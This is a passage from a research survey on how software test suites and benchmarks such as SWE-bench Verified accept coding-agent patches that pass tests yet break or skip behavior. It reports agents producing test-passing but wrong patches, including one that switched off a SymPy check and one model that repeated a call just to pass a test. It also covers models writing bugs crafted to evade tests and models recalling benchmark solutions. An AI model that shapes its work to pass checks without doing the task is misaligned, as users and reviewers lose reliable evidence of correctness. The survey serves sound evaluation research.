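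On the other hand, a big mistake is often easier to catch than a small one. If an agent drops a feature, any test that checks the feature's result will fail. Mutants can also be made more realistic. Wang and colleagues gave language models examples from 130,000 real bugs and trained them on mutants that had matched real bugs. For 92.61% of the real bugs in their evaluation, the tests that exposed the bug also detected the mutants, compared with 57.86% and 31.99% for two earlier methods based on language models. Just's team used a stricter criterion, counting only mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. The 130,000 examples were also bugs with a fix in one place, so they provide little evidence about mistakes spread across a codebase. Two other methods, SWE-ABS and STING, use wrong patches to look for gaps in tests.

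### Mutants written to evade the tests

Most mutation tools change code without reference to its tests. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a programming problem, its correct solution and its tests, and asked it to introduce a subtle bug that those tests would miss. They used EvalPlus, which adds many more tests to two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They gave the model only the original tests, an average of 7.7 per problem for HumanEval and 3 for MBPP. They counted a mutant as a verified fault if it passed all of the original tests and failed at least one of the added ones.

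Given one attempt per problem and access to the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced verified faults for 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems (87.8%). Without the tests, it produced them for 20 (12.2%). The rule-based tool mutmut made 2,841 mutants for the same problems, of which 126 (4.4%) were verified faults. On MBPP, the rates were 79.1%, 23.0% and 5.7%, in the same order. The percentages understate mutmut's performance, since it found nearly as many HumanEval faults in total as Gemini did with the tests. But someone has to run and sort through thousands of mutants to find them. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, a smaller model, needed 36.6 seconds per verified HumanEval fault when it could see the tests, compared with 54.0 for mutmut.

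Some mutants also passed the hidden tests. One of the researchers examined the 65 of these that Gemini had written when shown the tests, and judged 49 to be genuine faults, seven to depend on an ambiguous problem description and nine to be equivalent to the original code. One HumanEval problem asks how often a substring occurs in a string, but none of its tests tried an empty substring.

Feedback from failed tests could largely replace seeing them in advance. When Gemini had up to three tries and was told which test had failed, its success rate without seeing the tests rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. Coding agents similarly revise their patches until the tests pass. They aren't normally trying to plant bugs, as Gemini was here, so these rates don't predict how often they will break something. The rates do show that changes that pass the tests but break other behavior are easy to find, at least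 for short functions with only a few tests.

The experiment also shows that a mutation score depends heavily on how the mutants are made. On the same programs, the original HumanEval tests killed 83% of the mutants that mutmut generated, 87% of those that Gemini wrote without access to the tests, and 3% of those it wrote with access to them. These figures exclude mutants that failed to run or timed out.

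### What a score can be used for

Mutation testing is best supported as a way to find specific gaps in a test suite, which depends more on the surviving mutants than on the score. Google uses it this way. According to *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Google's system shows developers only one mutant per line of code, because evaluating all of them would take too many resources and developers couldn't act on a full list. This relies on the hypothesis that if the chosen mutant survives, most other mutants of that line would too. An earlier Google study, *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* (2018), measured the burden of unproductive mutants and concluded that trying to kill every mutant is "neither practical nor desirable". A function's surviving mutants can likewise help identify tests to add before an agent edits the function.

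A score can also help compare two suites for the same code if both are run against the same mutants. If an agent edits the tests and the suite no longer kills ten mutants it used to kill, it has lost ten specific checks, however well mutation scores correlate with real faults. A higher score is weaker evidence of improvement, particularly when the difference is small. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had different models write tests for three small web-style services. The model that had built the services wrote tests from the specification alone, which had a median mutation score of 96.3% and caught 90.6% of the faults planted in the services. Tests from another provider's model, which also saw the code before finishing them, scored 96.6% but caught only 85.1%.

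No mutation score guarantees that a change preserves behavior. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 built the services correctly, and its own tests had a median mutation score of 95.2%, but they still missed about 15% of the planted faults, each of which was a single local edit. One service accepted payments and used a key to recognize retries and avoid duplicate transactions. A planted fault tied this key to the login session instead of the user. Claude's tests missed the fault in all five runs, so a later change that introduced it could have charged customers twice if they logged in again and retried a payment.

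## SWE-bench: agent patches that pass the developers' tests but behave differently

Automatic tools were changing programs and judging the results with test suites long before language models could write code. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) presented the bug-fixing tool later known as GenProg. A user gave it a C program, a failing test that showed the bug, and a few passing tests for what the program had to keep doing. In SWE-bench's terms, the failing test was a fail-to-pass test and the passing tests were pass-to-pass tests.

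GenProg made many copies of the program and edited them at random by deleting, inserting or swapping statements. It concentrated on lines that ran in the failing test but not in the passing ones, and inserted only statements that already appeared in the program. It scored each copy by the tests it passed, kept editing the best ones, and stopped when a copy passed every test.

The passing tests were necessary because the easiest way to remove a bug is often to remove the feature that contains it. Weimer's team gives the example of a function that prints the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, it correctly prints 55 but then loops forever. A replacement that just prints the second number and exits would pass a test on those inputs. But for 1071 and 1029 it would print 1029 instead of 21, so a single passing test on that pair rules it out.

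### Repairs that deleted the feature

GenProg's developers later reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in programs such as PHP and gzip. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the 414 patches behind that figure and found that 304 produced wrong output on at least one input from the test suite they had passed. Many of the test scripts did not check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success.

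That left 110 plausible patches. Only five were correct, and they covered just two defects. Of the 110, 104 effectively deleted functionality, either by removing a statement or block or by inserting an early return or exit. Deletion can be the right fix, and according to the slides from Qi's talk, the correct patches also just deleted code. More often, a test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the feature along with the bug. One patch left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Others removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. The test suite had an input on which the check wrongly raised an error, but none that should raise one.

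Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for two. Kali's edits resemble those Descartes makes to find pseudo-tested methods, and both can pass when the tests don't check the behavior that was removed.

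The team also fixed the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and none after the team added two more tests. The stronger suite protected existing behavior but did not help GenProg find a correct fix. The team concluded that a suite with limited coverage may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want it to work, but not for a tool that has little other information. Today's coding agents can read the issue, the code and the documentation, so GenProg's failure rate is weak evidence about theirs.

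### Measuring overfitting with a second suite

A patch overfits if it passes the tests used to produce it but fails independent tests of the same program. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured this on 998 buggy versions of six small programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a correct solution. The researchers gave the instructor's suite to GenProg and another repair tool, and held out the second suite.

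Every accepted patch had, by definition, passed all the tests the tool used, but the median GenProg patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Some failures came from bugs the patch had left in place and others from behavior it had broken, so the team also compared held-out results before and after each repair. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. Coding agents usually work on such programs, since a mature project passes nearly all of its tests.

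Suites with lower coverage led to worse patches. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. However, these students were beginners who could not see the instructor's tests and knew only how many they had passed.

### How SWE-bench judges a patch

SWE-bench keeps its tests from the agent, which should make it harder to write a patch that fits only those tests. Each problem comes from a pull request, a set of changes that the project's developers proposed and accepted to resolve an issue. The benchmark judges a patch as follows:

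1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It does not see the tests from the pull request.
2. The benchmark applies the agent's patch, then updates the test files with the changes from the pull request.
3. It runs those test files and reads from the log whether every listed fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passed.

Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, tested how much the pass-to-pass tests add, using 449 problems from SWE-bench Verified and language models that revised failing patches. In one experiment, they showed the models the fail-to-pass tests but hid the pass-to-pass tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 223 patches that passed the visible tests, but 13 of them (5.8%) appeared to make the requested change and broke something else, failing a hidden regression test. The same happened with 22 of GPT-4o's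 194 patches (11.3%).

Overfitting was more common when the models worked from tests that another AI tool had written. Of the Claude patches that passed such a test without revision, 21.8% failed the benchmark's own tests. When the model could revise failing patches and their tests until the patches passed, 22 more did, but about two thirds of those failed the benchmark's tests. In one case, the model called a text-replacement function three times in a row just to pass a particular test.

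### Tests that the benchmark never ran

The benchmark's third step runs only the test files that the pull request changed, so a patch can break behavior that the developers tested in any other file and still count as a success.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured the effect on CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, three agents with a total of 877 accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. They ran all of each project's test files on every patch and looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. They repeated these tests 20 times with the reference patch to exclude unreliable ones, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for trailing spaces.

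They found that 68 of the patches, or 7.8%, failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting them as failures lowers the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One of these patches, by CodeStory, was for the web framework Django. The issue asked for session data to use an older encoding when a certain setting was on. The patch passed the tests in the changed files but failed one in another file, apparently because Django's existing decoder for the old format could not read what the patch wrote.

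The developers had left the other test files alone, so those files mostly describe behavior that the fix was not supposed to change. Wang and colleagues therefore treat all 68 failures as regressions. The projects' own suites could detect these regressions, but the benchmark didn't run the necessary tests. An agent can miss regressions in the same way if it runs only the tests nearest to its edit, so it matters how agents choose tests. TestPrune and TDAD address this problem.

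### PatchDiff: writing tests to tell two patches apart

Even a full test run can detect only differences that the developers thought to test. To look for others, the team built PatchDiff, which writes new tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It first runs the existing tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It then selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the change. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test of that function that distinguishes the patches.

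PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least one of 20 with the other. It also discards tests that go beyond the chosen functions. These rules remove unreliable tests and many irrelevant ones, but cannot show which patch is right.

| Agent | Accepted patches | Failed the full suite | Differed from the reference patch in PatchDiff's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
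| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) |
| All three | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

Of the 260 patches that differed, 215 had passed the developers' full suite, so running every existing test would have flagged only about one in six. The true share of differing patches may be higher than 29.6%, since PatchDiff used a small model, GPT-4o mini, and tried a limited number of functions. The auditor in *SWE-Proof* used another method and found differences in a similar share of patches.

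### A patch that switched off a check

One of the differing patches changed SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it creates them, but users can turn this off. With simplification off, creating the point (1, 2) failed with an error message that imaginary coordinates are not allowed.

The error came from a check on the imaginary part of each coordinate, which the function `im` computes. Normally `im(1)` simplifies to 0, which Python treats as false, so the check lets the point through. With simplification off, `im(1)` remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the check rejects the point. Here are simplified versions of the condition that triggers the error:

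```python
# Old code
if any(im(c) for c in coords): ...

# Reference patch
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords): ...

# CodeStory's patch
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords): ...
```

The reference patch checks whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero, which works with simplification on or off. CodeStory's patch skips the check when simplification is off (`evaluate` is false). Both patches let the user create the point from the bug report, and both passed the benchmark's tests.

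PatchDiff generated a test that tries to create a point with the imaginary number `I` as a coordinate while simplification is off. The reference patch correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's patch creates an invalid point. The old program rejected imaginary coordinates whether simplification was on or off, so CodeStory's patch fixed the reported bug but broke this check. The developers' tests had the same gap as in libtiff. They included a case where the check wrongly raised an error, but no case with simplification off where it should raise one.

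### Unfixed issues, broken behavior and legitimate alternatives

When an agent's patch behaves differently from the reference patch, the agent may have failed to fix the issue, broken existing behavior, or chosen another acceptable solution. To tell these cases apart, Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 differing patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly incorrect and four to be correct. They could not decide about the other 51.

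| Result of the inspection | Patches | Bearing on old behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the issue but broke other functionality | 11 | Broke it |
| Fixed the issue but added an unneeded, harmful change | 3 | Broke it |
| Fixed the issue only partly | 6 | None in itself |
| Contained a plain coding error | 2 | Depends on the case |
| Correct | 4 | None |
| Undecided | 51 | Unknown |

The first two rows bear directly on whether a patch preserves existing behavior. One patch in the second row fixed a Django bug but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. The partial fixes are a different kind of failure. One was supposed to make a scikit-learn clustering function accept fractions for a certain setting, but only some fractions worked and others still raised an error. This isn't a regression, since those fractions hadn't worked before either.

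Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference only because the reference included a change unrelated to the issue. PatchDiff had tested the other two with invalid inputs, for which the program's behavior is unspecified.

For most of the undecided patches, correctness depended on details that the issue never mentioned. In the plotting library Matplotlib, for example, saving a figure to a file with Python's pickle tool caused an error. CodeStory's patch fixed this by leaving out the object that draws the figure and setting it to None when the figure was loaded. With the reference patch, the object remained available after loading. The issue doesn't specify which behavior is right. But saving had failed in the reported situation, so there was no loaded figure whose behavior the patch could have broken. A patch's correctness can therefore be uncertain even when there is no doubt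 that it preserves existing behavior.

Comparing a patch with the old program as well as the reference would help separate these cases. PatchDiff runs its final checks only on the two patched programs, but the same tests could also run on the original:

| On a given test input | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The old program and the reference agree, but the agent's patch differs | Old behavior broken |
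| The reference differs from the old program, but the agent's patch doesn't | Requested change missing |
| All three differ | A faulty fix or a legitimate alternative |

The SymPy test belongs in the first row. Classifying a difference takes judgment, because the developers may have missed something too. In 13 of the 77 patches, the difference came from extra code for situations that the reference patch did not handle, which a user might or might not want. A user with a new request also has no reference patch, only the old program and the agent's version, and would have to work out whether the request called for each difference.

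In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from a change the agent made that wasn't in the reference patch. Only four differed because the agent left out a change that the reference patch included. Faulty additions accounted for eight of the 22 incorrect patches, so changes that nobody requested are a good place to start when reviewing a patch for regressions.

Half of the 22 incorrect patches passed the developers' full suite. If incorrect patches are equally common among the differing patches that nobody inspected, about 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. This total includes 23 patches that failed the full suite but PatchDiff had not flagged. The study's abstract gives the resulting inflation of the agents' scores as 6.2 percentage points, but the body gives 6.4, which fits its other figures better. The same calculation using only the 14 patches that clearly broke old behavior, plus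 those 23, gives about 8% of accepted patches. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and two thirds of it is undecided, but it suggests that a large part of the inflation came from broken behavior and not just from unfixed issues.

### UTBoost: missing tests and misread results

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also used a language model to write more tests, but based them on the issue descriptions. When an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case. They found inadequate tests in 36 problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems.

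One of these problems was to make a curve-fitting feature in the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data. The existing test had gaps in both the x and y values. An IBM agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only the x values had a gap. Because the patch did not fully resolve the issue, this example shows a weakness in the fail-to-pass tests. UTBoost starts from the issue, so its results are generally better evidence of incomplete fixes than of damage elsewhere in the program.

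The team also found that the parser SWE-bench uses to read test logs mishandled entries that ran over several lines. This finding has more to do with preservation, because even a regression test with good assertions offers no protection if the system that runs it misreads the result. The parser recorded one Django test under its description, "Regression for #9362", instead of its name. Such errors affected the lists of tests for 271 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. For one Django problem, the parser garbled 55 entries in the pass-to-pass list.

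Correcting the test-log parser exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests raised that total to 169, and there were another 176 in SWE-bench Lite. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 rankings on the December 2024 Verified leaderboard, although scores near the top moved by only about a percentage point. Amazon's agent dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, which tied it with another agent, devlo. Those scores are now out of date, but the errors would have affected any agent that the benchmark judged in the same way.

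### The status of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. By then, the best score had risen only six points in six months, to 80.9%, though this was far above the scores of the agents in the PatchDiff study.

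To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. The audit deliberately chose problems that were hard for models, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500.

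In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, tests for the code checker Pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests required features missing from the description. One SymPy problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

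These flaws mainly concern new behavior, because a pass-to-pass test passes on the old code and so cannot require a function that didn't exist yet. But the Pylint case shows how the two kinds of test can get mixed up. If an import in a test file fails, none of the file's tests run. Any tests of old behavior in that file would then fail before the change and pass after it, so they would look like fail-to-pass tests. An agent's patch might fail them even if it preserved all the old behavior.

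The second problem was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their reference patches from memory. Gemini could reproduce the developers' fix from a problem's ID alone. The tests for one Django problem required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description didn't mention. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A model that has memorized such details can pass tests that an equally able programmer without them would fail.

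OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The research group Epoch AI now marks the older benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Strengthened versions of the older benchmark, such as SWE-ABS and STING, can fill gaps in the tests, but adding tests does not address contamination from solutions a model saw in training.

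The PatchDiff results are still evidence about test suites, because if a patch disables a check and passes the tests, the tests missed that change regardless of what the model remembers. But contamination makes the percentages harder to apply to other projects. A model that remembers the developers' patch can copy how they preserved old behavior, including behavior that no test checks. In a company's private code, it would have no such patch to remember, so its changes could diverge more often than they do on SWE-bench Verified.

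## SWE-ABS and STING: using wrong patches to find gaps in tests

PatchDiff can look for a gap in a test suite only after an agent has produced a patch to compare with the reference. SWE-ABS and STING, both from 2026, create their own wrong patches. They take a SWE-bench problem, alter the reference patch so that it is wrong, and run the existing tests on it. If the altered patch passes, the tests have a gap, and a language model writes a new test that the reference patch passes and the altered one fails.

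SWE-ABS and STING use mutation testing, with the reference patch as the original. The experiment with Gemini showed that language models can write mutants of short functions that are wrong but still pass the tests. The two newer projects generate such mutants in large programs such as Django, then check whether the added tests also reject patches that real agents submitted.

### A password that was always a string

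One Django problem asks for a change in how Django starts PostgreSQL's command-line client. Django should call Python's `subprocess.run` and pass the database password in an environment variable named `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables have to be strings, so the reference patch converts the password:

```python
# Reference patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# An agent's patch
if passwd:
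    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The developers' test used the password "secret" and checked that "secret" arrived. Converting a string to a string changes nothing, so the test passes with or without the conversion. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 agent patches that left out the conversion and passed the original tests. All 25 failed a new test that used a non-string password.

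The original test already runs and checks this line, so only a new input could reveal the gap. But the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention non-string passwords, so the new test takes that requirement from the reference patch. The test also doesn't show that the 25 patches broke anything, since that depends on whether the old client accepted such passwords.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens a suite

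SWE-ABS works in two stages, with GPT-5 as its default model. The first stage writes tests for the code that the fix affects:

1. The model reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests for the fix, and writes more tests for unusual cases.
2. It checks its own tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message or an order that the issue doesn't require. It loosens those tests, and the reference patch must still pass them.
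3. A program-slicing tool finds the lines that the patch affects or depends on. It starts at the changed lines and follows variables forward to the code that uses them and backward to the code that sets them.
4. A coverage tool lists which of those lines the tests have not run, and the model writes tests to run them.

In the Django fix, slicing forward from the `PGPASSWORD` line leads to the call to `subprocess.run`, and slicing backward leads to the line that sets `passwd`. The tool analyzes only the function or class that the patch changed. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it can miss regressions in other parts of the program, where many of them occur.

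The second step loosened a test for a problem from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix corrected a misleading error message about missing columns, and the model's first test required the message to contain a particular complete sentence. The loosened test checks only for "expected", "found", "first column" and the names of two columns. It accepts more patches but would still reject a clear message that used other words.

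The second stage looks for wrong patches that the tests accept:

5. The model writes up to two mutants per problem, each of which should be subtly wrong but pass the developers' tests.
6. Three language models vote on whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch.
7. If a mutant that behaves differently also passes the tests from the first stage, the model adds a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

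Another Astropy problem gives a typical mutant. Files in a format called QDP use the word NO to mark a missing value, and the issue asked Astropy to accept it in any mixture of capital and small letters:

```python
# Reference patch
if v.upper() == "NO": ...

# Mutant
if v == "NO" or v == "no": ...
```

The developers had tested only "NO" and "no", so the mutant survived. A test with "No" would kill it.

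The vote in step 6 is necessary because a mutant's code may not match the model's explanation of it. For a Matplotlib problem, the explanation described how the mutant confused two grid settings, but the code differed from the reference patch only in a missing comment. Yu and colleagues classified 100 mutants by hand and agreed with the vote on 98.

### One accepted patch in five

The team ran the strengthened suites on patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. UTBoost's added tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

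SWE-ABS counts a problem as "strengthened" if at least one patch that used to pass now fails, which happened in 251 of the 500 problems. The tests from steps 1 and 2 were enough for 190 of them. Using slicing and coverage to find lines that no test runs added only eight more, while using mutants to find wrong patches that still pass added another 53. Most of the gain therefore came from asking a capable model for more tests while showing it the reference patch.

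The method also found gaps in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement. At least one accepted patch failed in 97 of 150 sampled problems (64.7%). This doesn't show that Pro's tests are weaker than Verified's, because the team sampled only Pro problems that some agent had already solved, while the 251 Verified problems are out of all 500. But a benchmark can evidently be harder for agents without having stronger tests. The best agent had solved 45.89% of Pro's problems when the team collected the patches. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro's public problems in eight months. Far more patches are therefore now accepted on the basis of those tests.

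### STING: keeping only tests that survive rewrites

*Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a similar tool called STING. To make mutants, STING applies 32 fixed rules, such as replacing a condition with False, inside the functions that the reference patch changed. It also prompts GPT-5-mini to write ten wrong versions of the patch. After removing duplicates and mutants that look equivalent, STING runs the developers' tests on the rest. It then gives the model each mutant that passes, along with the reference patch, and prompts it to write tests that tell them apart.

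STING keeps a new test only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The reference patch passes it.
- At least one surviving mutant fails it.
- Rewritten versions of the reference patch that behave identically also pass it. The rewrites rename variables, swap the two sides of a comparison, or turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop.
- A language model judges that it checks behavior and not a detail of the implementation.

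The last two conditions removed 23% of the candidates, leaving 1,014 tests for 211 problems. These tests rejected 329 patches from ten leading agents that had previously passed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

One of those patches clearly causes a regression. Django's `escape()` function replaces special characters in text with codes, and `urlize()` reverses that replacement before it processes web addresses. The issue was a request to change the format of the codes. The reference patch updated both functions, but TRAE's patch updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still looked for the old format. The developers' test passed because it checked only `escape()`. STING first altered `urlize()` and found that no test failed, then wrote a test that sends text through both functions and checks the resulting link.

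Li and colleagues read 66 of the rejected patches. Of these, 27 had failed end-to-end tests like this, which check how a change affects the code that depends on it. Another 36 had failed because of an input the developers hadn't tried, and three because the new test first changed the state of an object. The team doesn't report how many of the 66 broke old behavior and how many only left the requested fix incomplete.

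The team also examined the surviving mutants in 77 problems to see why the original tests had missed them. In 43 problems, the tests covered too few inputs, and in 15 they did not run a path that the patch had changed. In 13, they checked too little of the result. For example, one fix made a loop over Django's paginator produce `Page` objects instead of raw lists. The test converted everything to lists before comparing, so three mutants that returned raw data passed.

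The other six depended on the program's environment. One of them is the password problem, whose test had a second gap besides the missing conversion. The test always started with `PGPASSWORD` unset, so even with more varied passwords it could not have caught a mutant that failed when the variable was already set.

### What each project counts as a gap

STING found at least one surviving mutant in 385 of the 500 problems (77%). This figure isn't directly comparable to the 50.2% from SWE-ABS, which counts a problem only if an agent's accepted patch fails a new test. The SWE-ABS figure therefore depends on which agents had tried the problem and what mistakes they made. STING counts any problem where a mutant survives, even if no agent has ever made that mistake.

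The second question matters more to someone about to give an agent a new task, since nobody knows yet what mistake the agent will make. But the 77% depends on filters for equivalent mutants, which can't catch all of them. A test that passes on the reference patch and fails on a mutant shows that the two behave differently. STING kept such tests for 211 problems, so at least 42% have a demonstrated gap. For the remaining survivors, the model may have failed to find a revealing test, or there may have been no difference to reveal.

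Five agents appear near the top of the results in both studies, with the same original scores:

| Agent | Original tests | With STING's tests | With SWE-ABS's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 69.4% | 63.8% |
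| ACoder | 76.4% | 69.0% | 61.8% |

(STING's own table prints 71.4% for the first agent, but the 32 rejected patches listed there amount to 6.4 points, not 7.4.)

SWE-ABS rejects about twice as many of these agents' patches. It may have found more real faults, because it used a larger model and had tests for more problems. It may also have rejected more correct patches. The scores don't show which of these explains the difference.

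### When a stronger test rejects a correct patch

Wu and colleagues point out that if the patches stay the same, adding tests cannot increase the number that pass. A drop in scores is therefore no evidence that the new tests are good, because a test that rejected every patch would reduce every agent's score to zero.

The danger is greatest when the model writing the tests can see the reference patch, as it can in both projects. The testing tool pytest used to crash under certain settings when it displayed a parameter made of raw bytes. The reference patch fixed this with a function that safely displays any value, and also limited the function's output to 42 characters. Nothing in the issue required that limit, and the function's default is 240. SWE-ABS still produced a test that failed any patch whose output exceeded 42 characters.

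Yu and colleagues checked all 500 problems by hand for such tests and found them in 53, even though the model had already gone through its own tests to loosen them. They corrected or deleted the faulty tests before computing the main results. They call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that this is a share of problems. The share of correct patches that the tests rejected could be higher or lower.

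Leaving out the 53 problems gives a more cautious result. The strengthened suites then reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original 11,041, and agents' scores drop by an average of 11.22 points instead of 14.56. So most of the effect doesn't depend on the corrected tests.

Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of mistake. In their ICML 2026 slides, they attribute 46% to wrong logic, 29% to incomplete fixes, 13% to mismatched data types and 12% to boundary cases. The people sorting the patches agreed only moderately, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had no category for correct patches that the test should have accepted, so the results are weak evidence that all 100 were wrong.

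STING's evidence on this point is somewhat better. Two members of the team read 66 patches to judge whether each was wrong or merely different from the reference, and they concluded that all were invalid. Elsewhere the paper mentions one ambiguous case. But 66 is a small sample, and the judges had built the tool. STING's rewrites can catch a test that depends on a variable's name, but they can't catch one that enforces an incidental choice in the reference patch's behavior, like the 42-character limit, because every rewrite keeps that behavior. Only the language model's judgment can screen out such a test.

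OpenAI's audit found that the developers' own tests can have the same fault. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had already listed overly specific unit tests among the original benchmark's main problems.

### Solution bias and weak specification

A reference patch is a single correct program, so a test that accepts it might still reject every other correct one. To measure both kinds of error, one needs many correct and incorrect patches for the same problem. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, collected them and named the two errors:

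- **Solution bias** means that a test rejects correct patches because it depends on a particular implementation.
- **Weak specification** means that a test doesn't sufficiently check the required behavior, so incorrect patches can pass.

A single test can reject correct patches and also admit wrong ones. Suppose the shop wants `fee` to raise an error for negative totals, and the reference patch gives the message "total must not be negative". A test that calls `fee(-1, False)` and requires exactly that message rejects a patch whose message is "negative total", which the shop would accept. It also admits a patch that checks totals only for non-members, so that `fee(-1, True)` still returns 0.

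SWEPatchTest has 619 problems in ten programming languages, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches for each. It evaluates tests that coding agents write, not the benchmarks' official suites. An agent submits tests for an issue, and the benchmark runs them on the buggy program, the reference patch and all the other patches. The table shows the average results for five of the 12 agent configurations:

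| Model | Correct patches not accepted | Incorrect patches not rejected | Problems with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.8% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.8% | 16.3% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.2% | 14.1% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.4% | 19.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 25.9% | 5.5% |

A problem counts in the last column only if the tests fail on the buggy program, pass on the reference patch, and classify every other patch correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests met the first two conditions on 59.3% of the problems but all three on only 9.2%. Many benchmarks check tests against only the old program and one good patch, which misses most of these failures.

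For four of the five models, the tests were much worse at accepting correct patches than at rejecting incorrect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected more incorrect patches than any other model's, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. An agent that used them to choose among its own patches would discard many correct ones.

The first two columns are upper limits on solution bias and weak specification. If a test run timed out or crashed for an unrelated reason, Lu and colleagues counted it as neither accepting nor rejecting the patch. Some tests also reject correct patches because their expected result is wrong, not because they are tied to one implementation. A patch counts as "correct" if it passes the official tests. The team removed problems whose official tests looked weak or too specific, but some labels are probably still wrong. They also removed problems that were easy to reproduce,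 so the rates would likely be better on ordinary issues.

A problem from the web server Caddy shows that the labels can be hard to interpret. Caddy failed to start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the reference patch, but they ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests demand. Altogether, they rejected 66.2% of the incorrect patches and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. Requiring an error is a clear case of solution bias. Ignoring the order is harder to judge, because the issue doesn't specify one. If the order is irrelevant, the official tests are too strict.

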